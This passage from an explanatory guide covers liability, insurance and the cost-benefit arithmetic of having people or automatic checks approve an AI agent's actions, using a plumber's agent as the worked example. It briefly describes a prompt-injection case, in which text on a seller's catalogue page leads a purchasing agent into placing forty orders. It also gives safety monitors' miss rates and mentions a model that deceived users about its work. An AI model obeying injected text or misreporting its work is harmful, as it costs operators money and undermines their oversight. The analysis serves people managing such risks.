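The plumber is an individual, but the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so she could claim for family photographs but not for invoices kept on the same laptop. The exclusion for physical property covers only things used *exclusively* for professional purposes, so she could claim for a laptop that she also uses at home. The exclusion for data does not include the word "exclusively", so if she keeps her family's and her customers' phone numbers in one file, a maker could argue that the whole file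 falls outside the directive.

The directive also does not compensate purely financial losses, so it would not help with the printer or the wrong promise. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, and this exemption may cover OpenClaw. To prove a defect, the claimant has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A mistake alone does not prove this, and a maker that warned about errors will use the warning in its defence.

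The new rules may not cover agents that were already on sale when they began. OpenAI brought dots to more European subscribers on 2 December, a week before the start date, so a claimant might have to argue that a later update made dots a new product. The directive also takes effect through national laws, which EU countries had to adopt by 9 December. If a country is late, its residents generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so a claimant has to check her own country's law.

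In the United States, the contract with the agent's maker mostly determines who pays for lost files. Product liability law there developed around physical injury and damaged property, and courts have often been reluctant to extend it to lost data or income.

### Makers' terms and insurance

Contracts usually favour the agent's maker. OpenAI's US terms of use, published in December 2024, required users to check output before relying on it and capped the company's liability at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. For a user who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap was $240, regardless of how much damage the agent did. OpenClaw's open-source licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims all liability. Consumer law can override such terms, and in the EU a maker cannot use a contract to avoid liability under the Product Liability Directive.

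Cost is also an obstacle for a US user who wants to challenge the terms, because a lawyer would charge far more than the $250 by which the printer went over budget. Most online services require arbitration and rule out group claims. Participants in a Consumer Bankers Association symposium, who included banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, doubted that many people would bring small claims against agents' makers.

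Insurance may not cover the loss. A standard US general liability policy covers injuries and damage to physical property. Electronic data usually does not count as property, so the policy would not cover deleted invoices even if it had no clause about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Because the clauses are optional, two plumbers with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

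Professional liability insurance is the relevant cover for a wrong quote or bad advice, provided the policy does not exclude AI. Cyber insurance may pay to restore files, but some policies cover only attacks, not an agent's mistakes. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling specialist policies through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Such a policy suits a company that has measured how well its chatbot works, but a plumber whose agent had a single day of errors would find it hard to claim. She could instead ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers messages, purchases and deletions by an AI agent.

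### What a limited company protects

Suppose a plumber's AI agent makes a promise that leads to a $30,000 claim. If she is a sole trader, she owes all of it, and the customer can pursue her savings as well as her business account. If the agent made the promise on behalf of a company with only $12,000, the company can pay no more than that. Its owner loses what she put into it, and the customer bears the other $18,000.

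Limited liability protects an owner only from her company's debts to other people. If the company's agent buys the wrong printer or deletes its files, she still bears the loss through her company. She also remains liable for any debt she personally guaranteed, and banks often require such guarantees from owners of small firms. In many places, she is liable for her own negligence too. A court may hold her liable for the company's debts if she treats its money as her own, so an agent that pays family bills from the company's account could weaken her protection.

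### Whether it matters that a person approved

The plumber's approval makes almost no difference to the customer. He cannot see whether she read the message, and a contract can exist even if nobody reviewed it. Approving the offer slightly weakens her position, because she can then hardly argue that it was not hers. In a negligence claim, a record of careful review might help her show that she took reasonable care, but a record that she approved an obvious error would help the customer.

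Approval also matters less than people might expect between the user and her bank, because once she has handed over her login, the bank can argue that she authorised whatever followed, whether or not the agent asked for her approval. Bank of America wants a stricter arrangement, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in October that it was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

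A user's approval matters most in a dispute with the agent's maker, which US statutes leave to general contract and agency law. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's limits but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The user never ruled out such a connection, but she could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. That argument would be much weaker if she had approved a prompt that showed the one-hour connection.

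The outcome then depends on evidence of what she saw. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* predicts that disputes will increasingly be decided by whether anyone can prove what the user authorised. If the prompt for the printer showed $400 and she tapped "approve", she has little basis for a complaint. If it showed $150 and the agent paid $400, a screenshot could win her case. If an automatic check approved the purchase, she never saw a price, so the best evidence is her original instruction. "Buy a printer for no more than $150" would support her claim far better than "get me a decent printer".

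## Working out the choice for a given task

The plumber will probably bear the loss herself when her agent makes a mistake, so she needs to decide how much to check its work. Whether an approval step is worth having depends on the chance p that an action is harmful, the loss L if it is, the share d of harmful actions that a review catches, and the cost c of reviewing one action.

Without review, each action costs her p × L on average. A review prevents a share d of that loss, so it pays when:

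d × p × L > c

The reviewer can be a person or an automatic check. The rule covers only who approves the agent's actions, so the user has to decide separately whether the agent should be always on.

### A month of the plumber's agent

Suppose her agent takes 400 actions a month, one in 2,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $5,000, and her time is worth $0.50 a minute. Under these assumptions, the agent takes a harmful action about once every five months, and the average loss is $2.50 per action.

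If she spends half a minute on each prompt, c is $0.25. If she catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, each review saves $0.34, slightly more than it costs. A one-minute review costs $0.50 and saves $2.00 if it catches 80% of harmful actions, which is another assumption. The automatic check caught 89% in the same experiment. If it costs nothing to run and wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, the rate Anthropic reported for its employees' work, she would have 1.6 false stops a month and might spend $2 of her time on each.

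| Who reviews the 400 actions | Monthly cost if L is $5,000 | Monthly cost if L is $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000 | $100 |
| The plumber, half a minute each, catching 13.6% | $964 | $186 |
| The plumber, one minute each, catching 80% | $400 | $220 |
| An automatic check, catching 89% | about $113 | about $14 |

Each figure is the cost of reviewing plus the losses that review doesn't prevent. For one-minute review in the $5,000 case, that is $200 of her time plus $200 of losses.

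When a mistake costs $500, she loses money by reviewing every action herself. One-minute review starts to save her money when L reaches $1,250, and half-minute review does so at about $3,700. The $500 column also applies if the loss is still $5,000 but only one action in 20,000 is harmful, because the rule depends on p multiplied by L.

These costs also affect whether she should use the agent at all. At $30 an hour, if she reviews its work carefully in the $5,000 case, the agent must save her more than 13 hours a month to be worth using. With the automatic check, the break-even point is less than four hours a month.

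Under this rule, a small difference in skill can lead to a large difference in behaviour. In the $5,000 case, a one-minute review is worthwhile only if it catches more than 20% of harmful actions, so someone who catches 21% should read every prompt and someone who catches 19% should read none. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove that the same kind of jump occurs in a fuller model, where a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. They also assume that extra checking has diminishing returns because people find the obvious errors first, so a second minute on each prompt would probably catch less than the first.

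### How far to trust the inputs

The table counts the automatic check's false stops but not the plumber's, which makes the check look worse by comparison. With the clearest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, people refused about 14% of harmless requests. If the plumber did the same, and each of these refusals cost $2, careful review in the $5,000 case would cost $514 instead of $400. She would probably refuse fewer, because harmful requests were far more common in that study than in her work.

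The check's error rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. In Ji and colleagues' tests with deliberately ambiguous tasks, it missed 81% of unsafe actions, partly because it does not examine ordinary file edits. It also blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions, according to besthub.dev's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The table below applies the published error rates to the plumber's month.

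| Evidence for the check's error rates | Monthly cost if L is $5,000 | Monthly cost if L is $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment (11% missed) | $113 | $14 |
| Real overreaching actions at Anthropic (17% missed) | $173 | $20 |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks (81% missed) | $968 | $239 |

On the ambiguous tasks, the check would save almost nothing in the $5,000 case and would cost more than having no review in the $500 case. The $2 figure for a false stop may be too high for programming, since Anthropic says the agent usually finds another way after a single retry, and too low for a blocked reply to a customer with a leak.

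Catch rates from coding tests may be too high or too low for the plumber's work. Unlike the testers, she would be protecting her own money and reading messages she understands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also warns that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions apply to actions an agent takes by itself. The check may miss more errors in her work than in code, because a polite message with the wrong date or price breaks none of its rules.

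The value chosen for d can matter more than the agent's quality. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of agents in large organisations, varied the assumed success rate of human review and found that this assumption, more than the agents' ability, determined how reliable the whole system could be. When the researchers assumed that people got 80% of reviewed cases right, no arrangement that let an agent handle some cases alone exceeded 77.5%.

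The plumber will find p hardest to estimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook with a similar approval rule, notes that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action for agents in real use. It suggests recording an agent's actions for a week and marking which were harmful. But if one action in 2,000 were harmful, a week of 100 actions would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. Even after a month of 400 actions with no harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 133. She would learn more by also counting small errors, such as a wrong date that she corrected, because they happen often enough to show which jobs the agent does badly.

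### Reviewing only some actions

Harm is rarely spread evenly across an agent's actions. Suppose 5% of them, or 20 a month, account for 90% of the expected harm. In the $5,000 case, careful review of those 20 costs $10 and prevents 80% of their $900 in expected harm. The remaining losses are $280, so the monthly total is $290, compared with $400 for careful review of everything. Selective review lets through $80 more harm but saves $190 of her time. In the $500 case, the monthly total is $38, and selective review is the only kind of human review here that is cheaper than no review.

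To choose the 20, she could ask whether she can undo an action and how much damage it would do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions this way, but notes that very fine categories become a burden to maintain. The data governance textbook gives such a policy for a manufacturer's purchasing agent. The agent may read and draft freely and may make small changes to records, but a person must approve every order, payment and deletion. If the instruction came from a web page or document instead of the buyer, the policy forbids irreversible actions altogether. It would have stopped the first bad order in the book's example, in which text on a seller's catalogue page leads the agent to place forty of them, all within its permissions.

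The saving disappears if the operator reviews the wrong 5% of actions. The plumber might review payments and deletions when most of the harm comes from promises in ordinary replies. If the 20 actions she reviews account for only 5% of the harm, she spends $10 to prevent $40 of losses, and her monthly cost is $970. If they account for none, her monthly cost is $1,010. She may not notice, because the actions she reviews will look fine. Reading ten of the other 380 each month would cost $5. Those ten would seldom include a harmful action, but they might include enough small errors to show that she is reviewing the wrong kinds of action.

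Selective review can also miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking actions, such as four separate offers of the same Thursday. To catch this, she needs to see the whole job. If the 400 actions belong to 20 jobs and she spends two minutes reviewing the plan for each job, the reviews cost her $20 a month. In the $5,000 case, they are worthwhile if they prevent more than 2% of the harm.

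She can combine the automatic check with careful review of the riskiest 20 actions. If she caught 80% of the harm that the check missed in those actions, the monthly cost would fall from $113 to about $44. She would probably catch less, because Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check allowed, compared with 13.6% overall. If her catch rate fell in the same proportion, the monthly cost would be about $93.

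The right amount of review can also change from day to day. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that earlier errors helped predict later ones in two collections of recorded agent runs. They call this analysis exploratory, partly because their error labels are provisional. If a recent error raises p from one in 2,000 to one in 200, a one-minute review in the $500 case saves $2.00 instead of $0.20. The plumber should therefore review the agent's work for a while after she catches a mistake, even if she normally doesn't. She can do this only if she finds out about the error, and the researchers' model assumes she does so at once.

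### Whether to leave the agent on

The value of always-on running is what the operator gains from actions taken while she is away, less the cost of readiness and the added risk. Suppose three enquiries reach the plumber at night each month, each is worth $200, and an immediate answer makes her 20 percentage points likelier to win the job:

3 × $200 × 0.20 = $120 a month

Half-hourly wake-ups cost $57.60 a month, which leaves her $62.40 before counting the risk. If the agent takes 60 extra actions at night, with p and L as in the $5,000 case, they add $150 in expected losses. Without review, running the agent all the time would lose her about $88 a month. An automatic check that catches 89% of errors cuts the added risk to about $17, which leaves a gain of about $45. If errors do twice as much damage at night because she notices them later, the gain falls to about $29.

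Requiring her approval doesn't help here, because waiting until she wakes up removes the advantage of an immediate answer. She could instead let the agent send one fixed message without approval. It might explain how to turn off the water and say when she will phone, without offering a date or a price. That would make L very small, though it might win fewer jobs than a firm offer.

The $200 should be her profit on the job. If she charges $200 but keeps only $80 after paying for parts and counting her own time, the three enquiries are worth $48 a month and don't cover the readiness cost. The 20 percentage points are also an assumption. She could compare how often customers booked after a quick reply and after a slow one, but she may have replied fastest to the customers who were already most likely to book.

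### Losses she could not survive

Expected cost is an average, and a single operator may go out of business before her losses average out. Suppose two agents each take 400 actions a month. One makes a $500 mistake in every 2,000 actions, and the other makes a $50,000 mistake in every 200,000. Each agent's mistakes cost $100 a month on average, so under the approval rule the plumber should not review every action herself in either case.

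If the plumber has savings of $15,000, she can absorb the $500 mistakes, but one $50,000 mistake could end her business. The chance of at least one $50,000 mistake is about 2.4% in a year of 4,800 actions (1 − (1 − 1/200,000)⁴⁸⁰⁰) and about 21% over ten years. A company with a hundred such agents would lose $50,000 about every five months and could set aside $10,000 a month to cover it. The plumber has no other agents to spread the loss over. She would also lose her business's future income, which isn't included in the $50,000.

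She might reasonably pay for careful review even though it costs $120 a month more than it saves on average. If the review catches 80% of the $50,000 mistakes, the yearly risk of suffering one falls to about 0.5%. People buy house insurance for the same reason, although the premiums exceed the average payout. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an agent's steps, suggests studying compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears.

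Limiting what the agent can do, for example by giving it a prepaid card, often takes less effort than reviewing its work. Promises the agent makes to customers need a separate limit, such as a maximum job size. L is also smaller if a bank, an insurer or a limited company would absorb part of the loss.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied similar choices before AI agents existed. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both look into possible projects. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project that suits her best. If she doesn't, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss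 keeps the right to refuse.

A permission prompt gives the plumber formal authority. When she was between two jobs and approved four offers of a Thursday appointment, the agent had real authority because she didn't have the relevant facts in mind. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems and points out that a system can also gain real authority by choosing which options people see. If the agent asks her to pick Thursday or Friday for a customer, she may never consider Monday.

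In the model, the boss's gain from learning enough to choose for herself is:

(1 − αe) × B

Here B is the value of her best option, e is the chance that the subordinate finds something to propose, and α is the proposal's average value to her as a share of B. Suppose the best reply to an enquiry is worth $200, the agent always proposes a reply, and its replies are worth 95% of the best one on average. The plumber then gains $10 by finding out enough to choose for herself, which justifies up to 20 minutes of her time. As with the approval rule, closer checking is worthwhile when more is at stake or the proposals are worse.

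Aghion and Tirole show that a boss loses real authority when she has too much to supervise or too little time. In their model of urgent decisions, checking delays a project that will soon be out of date, so she checks less when time is short. If the proposals are good enough, she approves them without checking. This is a problem for always-on agents because they are most valuable for urgent jobs, where a person is likely to check least before approving.

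The theory also describes a middle option, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss later reverses the action if it did enough harm to be worth reversing. The plumber could let her agent make calendar entries this way and check them each evening, but she could not let it send emails this way.

One of the main reasons to delegate to a human subordinate is that he may put more effort into finding good projects if the boss cannot overrule him. This part of the theory fits AI agents poorly, because software does not need that encouragement. The data governance textbook describes delegation to an AI agent as a problem in which the two sides' interests do not diverge and losses come from unclear instructions, missing information and unseen actions. That description may be too optimistic, since OpenAI scrapped one model partly because it deceived users about its work. Aghion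 and Tirole also assume that the boss cares only about average profit, so their model does not cover a loss that would ruin her.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on this theory by adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about the system accumulates. In a simple version, suppose the plumber first estimates that one action in 100 is harmful, then lowers her estimate to one in 100 + n after n harmless actions. If a mistake costs $500, a one-minute review costs more than it saves once her estimate falls below one in 800, which takes 700 harmless actions, or less than two months. If a mistake costs $5,000, she has to keep reviewing for almost 20 months.

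### How sharing changes the sum

Sharing an agent can raise both p and L. At the furniture workshop, twelve people may give conflicting instructions, and the agent can reach payroll as well as customers' orders. Suppose p is one in 1,000 and L is $8,000. If a one-minute review still catches 80% of harmful actions and costs $0.50, it saves an average of $6.40. If the workshop has a good backup and someone who can stop the agent quickly, L might fall to $1,000, which would reduce the saving to $0.80.

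The person who answers the prompt may bear little of the loss from a mistake. If an $8,000 mistake would only get an employee into trouble with the owner, and he would pay $200 to avoid that trouble, a one-minute review is worth just $0.16 to him, so he has a reason to skip it. Huang and colleagues show that this mismatch can leave an organisation worse off after it introduces AI, even if its workers act rationally and the AI raises the basic success rate. In their model, someone whose interests match the organisation's is never worse off for having the option to use AI. This applies to a single operator, provided she correctly judges the agent's errors and her own checking.

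Owners can have the same problem with each other. If two bakery partners split a $1,000 loss equally and p is one in 1,000, a review saves them $0.80 on average, or $0.40 each. Neither partner gains by spending $0.50 on the review alone, though both would gain if they shared the work. Aghion and Tirole find that splitting profits among more owners often reduces supervision in this way, although several supervisors can sometimes be better than one.

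A better agent can make the problem worse. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the 1997 model to a firm that uses both an employee and an AI system. As the AI improves, the employee has less reason to make an effort and may "fall asleep at the wheel". In one version of the model, an employee working alone always finds the right answer. If the firm adds an AI that finds it half the time and gives the AI the final decision, the employee's effort falls by half and the firm gets the right answer in only 75% of cases. That result depends on how burdensome effort is assumed to be, and a reliable enough AI would still be worth using.

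The workshop's owner can make review less of a burden on the employee by setting aside paid time for it. If he has an hour a week to check the agent's riskiest actions and no other work to finish in that hour, he gains nothing by rushing. The hour costs the owner $30 at the plumber's rate, and she can use the approval rule to choose which actions he checks.
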